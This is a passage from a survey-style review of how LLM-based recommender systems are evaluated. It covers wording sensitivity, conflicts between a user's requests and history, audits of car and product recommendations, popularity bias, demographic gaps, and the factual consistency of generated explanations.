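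Ambiguity and sensitivity to wording need different remedies. "Less action" could mean two action films in ten or none, and training can't reveal which a particular user means. The service can ask, or show its interpretation and let the user correct it. Sensitivity to wording is a fault in the model, since "no shooters" and "please leave out shooters" mean the same thing and should produce much the same list.

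Training on varied wording may reduce this fault. Goksu and colleagues fine-tuned their film recommender on several versions of each instruction, which differed in phrasing, emphasis, length and format. Some also contained small disturbances in the text. They also varied the presentation of the user's history without changing the films or their order. COREC avoids much of the problem by replacing free text with fixed tokens, but this allows a much smaller range of requests.

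A model that is sensitive to wording also makes it harder to measure how well it follows requests. If a list changes after a user adds a request, part of the change may come simply from the different wording. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) controls for this by comparing how recommendations change when the prompt mentions a fact about the user's identity with how they change under three paraphrases of the original instruction. Only the difference between the two can be attributed to the added fact.

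The same prompt can produce different answers when it is run again. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) therefore uses repeated runs of the same prompt as a baseline and reports that answers are less reproducible across paraphrases. It studies commercial systems that search for sources before they recommend a product. The search step amplifies the model's own sensitivity to wording, because a slightly different prompt can lead to different sources, which then change the answer.

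The main results for Mender, CTRL-Rec and the model from Lu and colleagues include no such comparison. A figure like 93.5% measures how often the model complies when researchers request a known category in their own wording. Customers will phrase the same request in many other ways, and the model could comply less often.

### When a request should override the history

A user's request often conflicts with their history. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who wants thoughtful long videos about history but has rarely watched any. A system that relies on past behaviour will keep offering what the user usually watches, although the request may be a better guide to what they would choose on reflection. But people state only a small part of what they want. Someone who asks for a comedy still expects the system to infer from their history which kind they enjoy.

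Each system's design settles this conflict, often implicitly. COREC's training gives a candidate one point for each constraint it meets and one point for being the item the user later bought. If a shopper sets only a price range and then buys a product outside it, that product gets one point, and so does any other product within the range. The loss compares only candidates with different point totals, so it never trains the model to rank the product within the range first.

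CTRL-Rec, by Carroll and colleagues, puts an explicit weight on the user's request. It ranks all films once by the user's history and once by the request, then combines the two ranks. In the Letterboxd study, the request has a weight of 0.995. If the weights add up to 1, the request dominates, but the history still counts in a large catalogue. For example, a film that ranks 10th for the request and 20,000th for the history gets a combined rank of about 110. A film that ranks 60th for the request and 500th for the history gets about 62, so it is placed above the first film.

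Hardly any of the experiments show how best to balance a user's request against their history. Lu and colleagues always asked the model either to recommend items from the hidden item's category or to avoid a different category, so it could obey the request and still predict what the user did. Mender's harder steering test comes closest to a real conflict, because the user's history and the sentence given to the model suggest different recommendations. However, it measures only whether the model follows the sentence, not whether a user would be happier with the result.

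How much a user's past behaviour should count depends partly on the type of request. A budget or an instruction never to show war films is a limit that no amount of past behaviour should outweigh. A weighted sum cannot guarantee this, because a high enough score from the history can always make up for a poor match with the request, so limits need a filter. A request for "more comedies" is a matter of degree, and the system can reasonably use the history to decide which comedies to show and how many. Some users even want the system to interpret their requests loosely. One participant in the Letterboxd study began with a detailed request and then decided to leave it vague, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

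A user who mentions their age or gender has not asked for recommendations typical of that group, but a language model may respond as if they had. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift* distinguishes stating a fact about oneself from making a request. When a user has only stated a fact, their history is usually a better guide to their individual preferences.

How long a request should last also matters. Someone shopping for a child's birthday wants the system to ignore their own history for an afternoon, while someone who has given up horror films wants a permanent change. CTRL-Rec accepts both kinds of request, as well as conditional ones such as "no politics after 8 p.m.", provided the system has the information needed to apply them.

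Platforms usually use A/B tests to decide how much weight to give each signal. If those tests reward clicks and viewing time, platforms will tend to give little weight to requests that reduce either, such as a wish to see fewer addictive videos. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set the balance themselves.

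## Checking whether a list serves the user

Suppose a parent asks for a family SUV or minivan with at least six seats for no more than 20,000 dollars, preferably with low running costs. A five-seat car is a bad recommendation, even if it exists and the language model names it correctly. If the model suggests a Honda Odyssey and people on a forum suggest a Toyota Sienna, both may be good recommendations.

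*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) uses this example to explain that good advice has to meet the user's firm requirements, rest on accurate facts about the product, and strike a reasonable balance among the user's preferences. A prefix tree ensures none of these. *A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) similarly points out that a real hotel is no use to a traveller if it is in the wrong city or has no rooms on the right dates.

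### From the request to the final pick

Hallak and colleagues at Nvidia divide written advice into steps and list 19 ways it can go wrong. The table applies the steps to the family car.

| Step | Family car | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the user stated | Six seats, 20,000 dollars, SUV or minivan | The answer leaves out the budget |
| Inferences and assumptions | The family may drive in snow | The answer presents this guess as something the parent said |
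| Firm constraints | At least six seats, at most 20,000 dollars | Six seats becomes five |
| Preferences | Low running costs | The answer treats a preference as a requirement |
| Candidates | A list of possible cars | The list contains no suitable car |
| Filtering | The cars that meet the constraints | A five-seat car stays on the list |
| Ranking and final pick | One car | The pick contradicts the stated priorities |

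An inference is based on the request, while an assumption comes from the model's general knowledge. If a user mentions harsh winters, the model has reason to ask about driving in snow, but not to make all-wheel drive a firm requirement.

In the worked example, the answer correctly records that the parent needs at least six seats and has $20,000, but then lists the constraint as "at least five", so a five-seat car passes the filter. Better product knowledge would not prevent this mistake, because it occurs before the model considers any cars. If the constraint were right but every candidate had five seats, the list of candidates would need fixing instead.

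Hallak and colleagues built a simple program that catches this error. It compares the numbers in the constraints with those in the request and flags any that differ by more than 10%. Five seats differs from six by 16.7%, so the answer scores 0.5 because the budget is right but the number of seats is wrong. Changing five to six raises the score to 1. The 10% tolerance is too loose for real use, since a price limit of 21,500 dollars would also pass.

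Some of the other automatic checks are much less reliable. The check for invented facts looks for shared words, so it often flags accurate paraphrases. It agreed with an AI assistant's closer reading in only 44 of 123 cases. The list of failures is therefore more useful for finding the mistake in a particular answer than for estimating how common each mistake is. The list also describes only what the model writes, which may not match the computation that produced the recommendation.

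### An audit of 3,129 car recommendations

The most direct test compares a recommended product with known facts about it. Hallak and colleagues took 149 requests from a Reddit car forum in which people specified a drivetrain, such as all-wheel drive, or a type of transmission. Seven models answered each request three times, giving 3,129 answers. The researchers checked the main recommendation in each answer against US and Canadian government records and manufacturers' specifications.

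| Model | Requirement met | Confirmed conflict | Unresolved or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama 70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Qwen 80B | 57 | 3 | 387 |
| Nemotron 49B | 59 | 3 | 385 |
| Llama 8B | 36 | 5 | 406 |
| Mistral 14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |
| Total | 356 | 34 | 2,739 |

Most answers ended up in the last column because a car's name often covers several versions. Without the model year, the version or the country of sale, the records may not show whether the car has all-wheel drive. About half of the requests did not make the country clear. The column also includes answers that openly described a trade-off or included a self-correction.

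The 34 conflicts make up 1.1% of all answers, but the true share could be higher. They make up 9% of the 390 answers with clear evidence, but those answers are not a random sample, so neither figure is an error rate. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 had no recorded conflicts, but their advice may still have contained errors, because more than 80% of their answers remained unresolved or fell into the other categories. The audit also ignored price, seating and reliability, and it relied on an AI assistant's reviews without independent human checks.

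Even so, the audit found clear failures to meet simple written requirements. Evidence was easier to find in a similar check of whether headphones had the requested wired or wireless connection. Of 924 answers, 795 met the requirement, none was confirmed to violate it, and the other 129 remained unknown.

### Comparing the model with a forum

Where product facts are missing, researchers can compare a model's recommendation with the products people suggested in reply to the same request. Across cars, laptops and headphones, the seven models named one of these products in 15% to 27% of answers. They named the product with the most community support in only 4% to 10%.

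Low agreement between a model's recommendations and a forum's is weak evidence that the model's advice is bad. If someone asks for a "large and cheap" car, forum users may favour a roomy one while the model recommends a less expensive one, and it is unclear from the request whether size or price matters more. There are also few replies to compare against. The median car request had five, and in a larger collection of car requests, the top product came from a single comment 82% of the time.

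Agreement with the collected product names is also weak evidence of good advice. The program that collected them did not check whether the commenter recommended the product, so a model could get credit for naming a car that someone had warned against. The program also recorded some fragments, such as "Hyundai has", as products.

Hallak and colleagues therefore also tested whether models would prefer the community's product to their own when shown both. For each of 150 car requests, they selected one product from the replies and had each model make three recommendations. When the community's product and the model's differed, the same model compared them in a new conversation without being told where either came from. They repeated the comparison with the order reversed and counted a preference for the community's car only if the model chose it both times.

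The six models that completed this test preferred the community's car in 1.9% (Llama 8B) to 6.5% (GPT-5.4) of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred it in 4.1%. For laptops, the rates were 11.0% for GPT-5.4 and 10.2% for Claude.

These low rates do not prove that the models' own recommendations were better. A model that recommends a car based on false information may use the same information when comparing it with another. Llama 8B's result also partly reflects inconsistency, because in 26% of comparisons it chose whichever car came first. A preference for the community's car does not prove that the first recommendation was bad either, since some models justified the switch with doubtful claims about the product.

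The test shows that a model does not always choose its own first recommendation in a direct comparison. Random variation in the first answer does not fully explain this. When the researchers removed deliberate randomness from that answer, GPT-5.4 still chose the community's car in 5.3% of comparisons and Claude in 3.1%.

### How the measurement can create a gain

A model may fail to recommend a suitable product because the product is not among its candidates, or because it is and the model chooses another. To separate these cases, Hallak and colleagues had Llama 70B list up to 40 products for each request and then choose one.

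| Product | Lists containing a community product | Community product chosen, if listed |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Cars | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% |

For laptops, the model nearly always listed a community product but chose one less than half the time. If the community product is suitable, a longer list would help little there, and the developer should look at filtering and ranking instead.

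For laptops, the model also recommended a community product more often when it chose from a list (44.9%) than in ordinary written answers (28.0%), but the two figures were measured differently. To score a written answer, a program had to find the recommended product in the text, and it succeeded in only 75% of the laptop samples. It could miss a clear recommendation, such as "Dell XPS 13", and count the answer as a failure. When the model chose from a list, it gave only a number, and every number was valid.

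Across 176 requests with three answers each, listing products first produced 89 more matches, 84 of them from the 54 requests where the program had missed a product in at least one written answer. On the other 122 requests, the gain was 1.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 9.6 to a gain of 12.3. Missed product names could therefore account for most of the apparent improvement. The 122 requests may also differ from the other 54 in other ways, so 1.4 points is not a corrected estimate of the gain.

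Searching the whole answer for a product name can overstate agreement, because a name later in the answer may belong to an alternative or to a product the model advises against. In a test on software recommendations, this method produced agreement 17 to 25 points higher than looking only at the opening recommendation.

The choice of competing products can also make a test misleading. In another test, four models saw one car from the forum beside four popular cars and chose the forum's car 57% to 63% of the time. A rule that always picked the least popular option, without reading the request, would have scored 86%. There is no evidence that the models used this shortcut, but because it works, a high score on the test does not show that a model understood the user's needs.

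### The limits of a hidden purchase

Like a comparison with one forum reply, the hidden-last-item test gives no credit for other suitable items. As *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) argues, a test based on the next click also depends on what the earlier system showed. Researchers can adjust for how often the earlier system showed each item, but the records contain no reaction to items the user never saw.

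A hit may also reveal little about the user. If many customers buy the same bestseller, a model can find the hidden item by recommending popular products. *Revisiting Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation Beyond the LLM Paradigm* (2025) cautions that a single hit hardly shows whether a model knows a person's preferences or only what is popular overall. It also points out that hiding each user's last purchase can leak information about the future. If one customer's last purchase was in March and another's was in June, the training data may include the second customer's purchases from April and May. The model then learns about trends that began after the March purchase it has to predict.

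The usual scores also ignore how bad the other recommendations are. Two lists that place the hidden film in the same position get the same score, even if one also contains three films the user dislikes. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (2025) proposes calculating the scores separately for items users liked and items they disliked. A good recommender should score high on the liked items and low on the disliked ones.

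These tests can still help compare models across many users, but they are poorly suited to judging how well a system serves one person. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) notes that a single user may have only a few hidden interactions. *ClawRec* (2026) treats the hidden behaviour as an example of a sensible next step, which a recommendation need not match exactly.

Another possible solution is to have a language model judge the items that users have not rated. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* tried this with 31 conventional recommenders. The language model first summarised each user's tastes, then used the summary to judge the unrated items. On films, this lowered the correlation (Kendall's tau) between a recommender's score and the popularity of its recommendations by 0.14, but on books it raised the correlation by 0.18. The book catalogue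 contained only 10,000 well-known titles, so most of the new positive judgements went to already popular books.

### Popular items

Recommending popular items is not a fault if the user likes them. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, therefore compared the popularity of recommended films with that of films the user had already watched. If *R* is the set of recommended films, *H* the user's history and $n_i$ the number of ratings for film *i*, their measure is

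$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \log n_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \log n_i$$

A value of zero means the recommendations match the user's usual level of popularity. If every recommended film has four times as many ratings as every film in the user's history, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. The logarithm keeps a few blockbusters from dominating the average.

The table shows their results on MovieLens. The language models had no fine-tuning on these data.

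| Recommender | HR@10 | Popularity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random films | 0.001 | −4.02 |
| Most popular films | 0.014 | 1.46 |
| Based on similar films | 0.282 | 0.96 |
| Based on similar users | 0.411 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.067 | 0.68 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.054 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.081 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, asked for niche films | 0.005 | −0.97 |

All three language models recommended films that were more popular than those in the user's history, but Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 favoured popular films less than the conventional recommenders did. They were also far less accurate. When asked for niche films, GPT-4 recommended films well below the users' usual level of popularity and had almost no hits. Lichtenberg and colleagues note that this comparison may be unfair to niche recommendations, because a suitable film outside the MovieLens catalogue counts as a miss.

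*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. The films GPT-4 recommended had an average of 96 interactions in the training data, compared with 100 for the most accurate conventional recommender and 182 for a list of the most popular films. On books, GPT-4 was more accurate than every conventional method, but its recommendations averaged 40 interactions, compared with 7 for the best method based on the books' descriptions. The paper tests only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its results are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4 may also have memorised much of the film data, as earlier research found for a related MovieLens dataset.

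Whether a language model favours popular items may depend on the task. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) reports no strong or consistent preference for them when models ranked a supplied list. However, *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that less popular items made up 40.0% of wrong predictions and 15.4% of correct ones in one comparison. In another, the shares were 44.5% and 38.6%. Both results would make sense if models have trouble recalling obscure items but can judge them reasonably well when given their names.

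### What can vary when every item is valid

Goksu and colleagues' film recommender shows how much can still change after a prefix tree has removed invented titles. Every version they compared after adding the masked training loss listed exactly ten real films, but in the versions for which they reported repeats, these took up about 8% to 11% of the places in the lists.

Moving "The" to the front of MovieLens titles, so that "Matrix, The (1999)" became "The Matrix (1999)", lowered HR@10 from 12.47% to 10.67%. It also reduced the share of the catalogue that appeared in at least one list from 48% to 41%. After the change, 18.4% of all films began with the same token, whereas no first token covered more than 1.8% of the original titles. That shared token gave almost no information about the film, so the model still had to choose among hundreds of films after generating it. This may not fully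 explain the drops, because the change also altered the text used in training.

Goksu and colleagues also examined how the recommender treated men and women, and people under 35 and those 35 or older. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in HR@10 between the two groups when the prompt does not mention gender or age. List overlap measures how similar a user's recommendations are with and without that information in the prompt. It is the number of films in both lists divided by the number in either, so two lists of ten that share nine films have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82.

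| Training data | HR@10 | Accuracy gap: gender | Accuracy gap: age | List overlap: gender | List overlap: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original titles | 12.47% | 0.45 points | 0.69 points | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Equal examples from men and women | 11.32% | 1.21 points | – | 0.82 | – |
| Equal examples from both age groups | 12.39% | – | 0.38 points | – | 0.83 |
| Added questions about film genres and plots | 12.24% | 0.10 points | 0.32 points | 0.83 | 0.82 |

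Balancing the examples by age narrowed the age gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but balancing them by gender lowered accuracy and widened the gender gap. The researchers also added training questions about the films, and both gaps narrowed.

The changes in the gaps are too small to support firm conclusions. The test included 3,620 men and 1,375 women, and with groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about one percentage point. Goksu and colleagues also trained each version only once, on a single dataset. The drop in overall accuracy after balancing by gender is somewhat better evidence, since the hidden film appeared in the list for 57 fewer users.

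An overlap of 0.83 means that mentioning a user's gender typically replaced about one film in ten. This may be partly ordinary sensitivity to wording. In the version with rewritten titles, rephrasing the request without adding information changed the list even more, giving an average overlap of 0.75. A changed list also does not prove discrimination, because the new recommendations might suit the user equally well.

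### Testing by scenario

No single score covers requirements, accuracy, popularity and differences between groups. Deldjoo and colleagues (2025) propose testing generative recommenders on realistic scenarios and reporting several measures for each. Before a test, researchers should specify which output they are evaluating, why, by what method and measure, at what stage of the system, and for whom. For example, a traveller may care most about a hotel's price, while the hotel's owner wants a fair chance of appearing in the list.

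Deldjoo and colleagues illustrate this with a request for an eco-friendly destination in Europe that costs under 500 dollars and has good public transport. They assess whether each of three invented answers is helpful, truthful and harmless.

| Answer | Helpful | Truthful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| London for 300 dollars, with no explanation | Yes | Cannot be assessed | Yes |
| Copenhagen for 800 dollars, with accurate praise of its transport | No, over budget | Yes | Yes |
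| Berlin for 450 dollars, with an insulting remark about "third-world cities" | Yes | Yes | No |

An average would hide that Copenhagen and Berlin fail for different reasons. Copenhagen needs a price filter, and Berlin needs different text. The verdict on London seems too generous. The answer gives only a city and a price, so a stricter assessment would mark the public transport and eco-friendliness requirements as unresolved, as Hallak and colleagues did with cars they could not verify.

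The example does not test an actual system, and the proposal does not specify who should make the judgements. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest language models as one option because human reviews are expensive, but they warn that a model may favour text written by models from its own family and may lack specialist knowledge.

User studies could settle some questions that records and language models cannot. The person who asked for a "large and cheap" car can say how much space they would give up to save 2,000 dollars. Researchers could show that person several recommendations with verified facts, without revealing which came from a model, and ask which cars they would consider buying. Researchers would also learn of good cars that nobody on the forum had mentioned.

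Live tests show how people respond to recommendations in ordinary use. A service can compare two versions on similar groups of users and track purchases, complaints and whether people return. It can also estimate whether a recommendation added anything. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), which describes Netflix's measurements, defines a title's contribution as the difference between the click rate with the full selection and the rate with that title removed. If members click on something else when the title is missing, its contribution is small, even if it normally gets many clicks.

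Clicks are a weaker sign of a good recommendation when a product's faults appear only after purchase. A parent may click on a five-seat car, and even buy it, before noticing that the family does not fit. The service would have to ask the parent after the family had used the car to find out whether the advice was good.

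## Checking whether explanations are true of the item

A recommender can pick a suitable car for a family and still give a false reason for the choice. If it says the car is cheap to run when it is expensive, the explanation misleads the family even though the car exists and has enough seats. User approval is a poor test for such errors because, as *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) notes, explanations that are not factual can still persuade people to accept a recommendation.

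### Learning to write like a reviewer

The first systems that explained recommendations in words filled fixed templates with product features and opinion words. The results were rigid and repetitive, so researchers turned to customer reviews, where people describe in their own words what they liked and disliked. *Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) describes the systems that followed. Att2Seq and NRT used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence. PETER and CER used Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and PEPLER fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. All five learned to generate the review or short tip that a given user wrote about a given item.

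This training rewards a model for guessing what a reviewer would write, whether or not it is true of the item. If most headphone reviews praise the sound, "great sound" is a good guess for any pair of headphones, including a pair that sounds bad. Reviews also contain much that doesn't help explain a recommendation, such as who received the product as a gift. Newer systems such as XRec therefore use a language model to turn each review into an explanatory paragraph before training. This removes the irrelevant details, but the training target still comes from one person's review.

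### Why BERTScore rewards text that sounds right

BERTScore compares an explanation with a reference text, as BLEU and ROUGE do, but it is more tolerant of rephrasing. It uses a language model to turn every token into a vector that reflects its context, then pairs each generated token $\hat{y}_j$ with the most similar token $y_i$ in the reference:

$$P_{BERT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(\hat{y}_j, y_i)$$

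Here *n* is the number of generated tokens, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Recall is calculated the same way, but starting from the reference tokens, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

BERTScore gives "the product is enjoyable" credit for matching "the product is fun". But "the material feels soft" also scores well against "the material feels cheap", because three of the four words are identical and the fourth is an adjective in the same position. An explanation that reads like a typical product review can therefore score well when its facts are wrong. Even unrelated English sentences tend to get high raw scores, so a BERTScore of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the text is correct.

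### Testing one statement at a time

A more direct method is to break the explanation into single claims and look for evidence for each. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, did this for Amazon toys, clothes, beauty products, sports goods and phone accessories. They had Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters extract statements from each review, with each statement's topic and whether it was positive, negative or neutral. For a review of a sweater bought for the writer's sister, the extracted statements covered the cute design, the cheap-feeling material and the accurate sizing, but did not mention the sister. They then used a fixed rule to join the statements into a reference explanation.

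Suppose a reviewer of *Copper Tide* writes that the rules are easy to learn, the artwork is beautiful, the pieces break easily, the games last too long, the timer is loud and the game suits families. The evidence then holds six statements. A model that has not seen this review generates an explanation with five:

| Generated statement | Evidence in the review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are easy to learn | The rules are easy to learn | Supported |
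| The artwork is beautiful | The artwork is beautiful | Supported |
| The pieces are sturdy | The pieces break easily | Contradicted |
| The game is good for travelling | None | Unsupported |
| The game is good value | None | Unsupported |

Statement precision is the share of generated statements that the evidence supports, here two out of five, or 40%. Statement recall is the share of the evidence that the explanation covers, here two out of six, or 33%.

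Recall matters because a model can reach high precision by writing one safe sentence. Measuring recall also exposes selective praise. In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues warn that a factually correct explanation can still give a biased picture by leaving out an item's bad points. An explanation of *Copper Tide* that mentioned only the rules and the artwork would have 100% precision but 33% recall.

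Kabongo and Guigue tested the statements in two ways. In the first, a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared each generated statement with the whole reference explanation, and each reference statement with the whole generated one. In the second, a smaller classifier compared statements in pairs. For each pair, it estimated the probability *E* that one statement entails the other, meaning that the second must be true if the first is, and the probability *C* that they contradict each other. Pairwise comparison requires little enough computation to run on a large scale, but the classifier is not given the full context.

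### Results for six models

The six models had BERTScore F1 values between 0.81 and 0.90. The table shows the range of each model's average results across the five product categories. The two middle columns contain Llama's judgements. The coherence score comes from the classifier and is based on *E* minus *C*.

| Model | Statement precision | Statement recall | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
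| NRT | 4.4–21.0% | 0.3–10.4% | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Att2Seq | 23.3–28.2% | 18.9–23.9% | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| CER | 19.1–26.0% | 11.8–16.8% | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| PETER | 18.5–24.4% | 12.0–15.0% | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| PEPLER | 15.7–25.6% | 12.5–20.8% | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| XRec | 23.0–32.9% | 19.1–29.9% | −0.08 to 0.03 |

Even in the best result, XRec's on sports goods, about two-thirds of the generated statements were unsupported. The similarity scores were also a poor guide to which models were better. XRec was among the worst on similarity but had the highest statement precision in four of the five categories.

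The two tests rank different models first. XRec has the highest precision in most categories when Llama is the judge, but the lowest coherence score for precision in all five. Kabongo and Guigue attribute such differences to context, since Llama receives the full reference and the classifier receives one statement at a time. They checked extracted statements by hand but did not compare either test's results with human judgments, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The finding that scores are low overall is better established, because it holds on both tests.

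Precision can mislead because, as Kabongo and Guigue explain, a model can score well on it by generating a few statements that are common in the data. On phone accessories, NRT had the highest precision of any model by the entailment measure, 24.8%, but a recall of only 3.7%.

The results are weak evidence about current language models. XRec, the most recent of the six, uses Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and several of the others do not use a pretrained language model.

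### False or only unsupported?

Precision was 33%, but some of the remaining 67% of statements may be true, because each explanation is checked against only one review, written by the user in question. *Copper Tide* may well be good for travelling, but a statement saying so counts as a failure if this reviewer did not mention travel. In the five categories, one review yields about five statements on average, while all the reviews of an item yield between 51 and 85, counting repetitions. The test therefore ignores more than 90% of what reviewers said about the item. To do well, a model has to predict which few points one person will raise, and an accurate product description could easily fail.

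The coherence score is the study's attempt to separate contradicted statements from unsupported ones. Entailment alone gives both a score near zero. Subtracting the probability of contradiction should push the contradicted ones below zero. For a generated statement $s'_k$ and the evidence statements $s_l$, the score is

$$\max_l \left(E_{kl} - C_{kl}\right)$$

Taking the maximum removes much of the difference in score between false and unsupported claims. "The pieces are sturdy" scores near −1 against "the pieces break easily", but near 0 against the five unrelated statements about rules, artwork and so on. The formula keeps the highest value, so this false claim ends up with about the same score as the unsupported claim about travel.

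XRec's average was still negative in four categories, which Kabongo and Guigue interpret as more contradiction than support. Under this formula, a statement scores below zero only if every piece of evidence leans towards contradicting it. That can happen when a review yields just one or two statements, or when the classifier mistakes unrelated statements for contradictory ones. The study shows that the explanations matched individual reviews poorly, but not how many of their claims were false.

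A better test of truth would compare each statement with the item's specifications and all its reviews, and would count contradicted and unresolved statements separately, as Hallak and colleagues did for car recommendations. Opinions would still be difficult to check, because buyers can disagree about whether the same rules are easy or confusing.

### Ranking statements instead of writing them

Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue propose avoiding the problem by ranking statements taken from existing reviews and showing the user the top few, instead of generating explanations. Researchers could then evaluate explanations with the same measures they use for recommendations, such as precision, recall and NDCG.

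For this to work, each statement must be explanatory, atomic and unique. "The product is easy to use" is explanatory, but "the product arrived while I was on vacation" is not. An atomic statement expresses one opinion about one aspect. "Fun and easy to use" fails this condition because half of it could be right and half wrong. Statements must be unique because a list with both "fun" and "enjoyable" would use two places for one idea.

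Kabongo and colleagues built a benchmark called STAR from Amazon reviews in four categories. One language model extracts candidate statements and a second removes those that break the rules. In samples that people checked, the second step raised the share of explanatory statements from 80–85% to 92–96%, and the share of atomic ones from 67–86% to 81–94%. To merge paraphrases, the system finds statements with similar vectors and the same sentiment, uses another model to confirm that each pair means the same thing, and splits groups whose statements differ too much in meaning. For toys, this reduced 472,843 distinct statements to 281,664. An earlier benchmark's method, which looked for shared wording, merged almost none of the statements.

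In each test case, the correct answers are the statements from the user's own hidden review of the item. In the global-level setting, the system must find them among all the statements in the dataset. In the item-level setting, it chooses only among statements that reviewers made about that item, which for toys number about 57 per item on average.

### Why counting beat the trained models

Kabongo and colleagues compared two trained models, BPER+ and ExpGCN, with simple rules that rank statements by how often they occur in the training data. ExpGCN, which learns from a graph of users, items and statements, came first in the global-level setting in all four categories. Its NDCG@10 ranged from 0.086 to 0.160, compared with 0.079 to 0.145 for the best counting rule in each category. The item-level results were different:

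| Method (NDCG@10, item-level) | Toys | Clothes | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.113 |
| Most frequent for this item | 0.099 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.083 |
| Most frequent overall | 0.182 | 0.254 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| Most frequent for this user | 0.270 | 0.253 | 0.182 | 0.163 |
| BPER+ | 0.185 | 0.247 | 0.171 | 0.144 |
| ExpGCN | 0.186 | 0.256 | 0.182 | 0.160 |

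Ranking statements by how often the user had previously made them beat ExpGCN by a wide margin on toys and roughly matched it elsewhere. Kabongo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in personalisation. The trained models are good at connecting statements to items, but this helps little when every candidate statement is about the right item. A model then only has to predict what the user cares about, and people tend to raise the same points from one review to the next.

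The design of the test may also partly explain these results. Ranking statements by their frequency in the item's earlier reviews did worse than a random order, which is hard to explain by a lack of personalisation alone. The candidates include statements from the hidden review, and some of these may appear in no earlier review of the item. Ranking by frequency puts such statements last, while a random order can place them anywhere. ExpGCN adds a user score and an item score, so the item score could lower its performance in the same way. Consistent with this, BPER+ improved steadily as the researchers gave more weight to the user's side. A real service could not choose from a review that the customer has not written yet, so a fairer test would limit the candidates to statements from earlier reviews.

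### What ranking gives up

Kabongo and colleagues write that ranking eliminates invented claims "by construction", but in the global-level setting it does not prevent false ones. For example, "The product is waterproof" may come from a real review of one watch and be false of another. The item-level setting offers a stronger guarantee because each statement comes from a review of the item itself, but reviewers can be wrong and extraction can add errors. The researchers show a jigsaw puzzle for which the extracted statements include invented facts or contradict the review, but they do not report how often such errors occur.

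Ranking also makes explanations less fluent. For example, the extraction model turned a review praising a toy set into "the product is enjoyable to use", "the product is of great quality" and "the product is a toy". These statements are easy to check, but a customer would find the list stilted, and the third gives no reason to buy the set.

The loss of fit to the user's request may be more serious. A parent who asks for a car with six seats and low running costs wants to know how the recommended car meets those needs. If no reviewer mentioned the seats, there is no statement about them to rank, and a new car without reviews has no statements at all. A ranked statement also cannot connect the car to something else the parent said. Generated explanations do not always do this either. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) reports that even systems that first retrieve evidence can produce text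 that is true but generic.

A compromise would be to rank the statements first and then have a language model combine them into a short paragraph. The model could again invent claims, but the paragraph would be easier to check against a short, known list of statements. Kabongo and colleagues did not test this or ask users which form they prefer.

### Controlling what the model extracts from reviews

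Both evaluation methods depend on a language model extracting the right statements. An extraction error can make a false explanation look supported, or a true one look unsupported. In *HADSF*, Nie and Sun (2025) try to limit such errors by fixing in advance which aspects of a product the model may extract.

Their system first has a large model list the aspects mentioned in samples of the reviews, and merges near-synonyms such as "ambiance" and "atmosphere". A list of 10 or 15 aspects worked best. A smaller model then records an aspect, an opinion and a sentiment for every point it finds in each review. Its prompt contains the list and the aspects that have come up before for this user and this item.

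Nie and Sun measure hallucination during extraction in two ways. The aspect drift rate is the share of extracted aspects that are not on the list. If one aspect in ten is missing from it, the rate is 10%. The opinion fidelity rate measures how close each extracted opinion *o* is to the most similar passage *p* of about the same length in the review:

$$\text{fidelity}(o) = \max_{p} \cos(o, p)$$

An opinion that appears word for word in the review gets a 1. Across ten models and three datasets, the drift rate ranged from 0.4% to 16.1% and the average fidelity from 0.72 to 0.99.

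Neither number directly measures truth. Drift measures adherence to the list more than invention, because an aspect missing from the list can still be in the review. Fidelity is a cosine similarity and, like BERTScore, can stay high when one changed word reverses the review's opinion. It also ignores which aspect the opinion is assigned to. In one of Nie and Sun's examples, a reviewer writes that an instrument "had a nice feeling", and the model assigns this to "design". The opinion is copied exactly and gets the maximum score, but the reviewer may have meant how the instrument feels to play.

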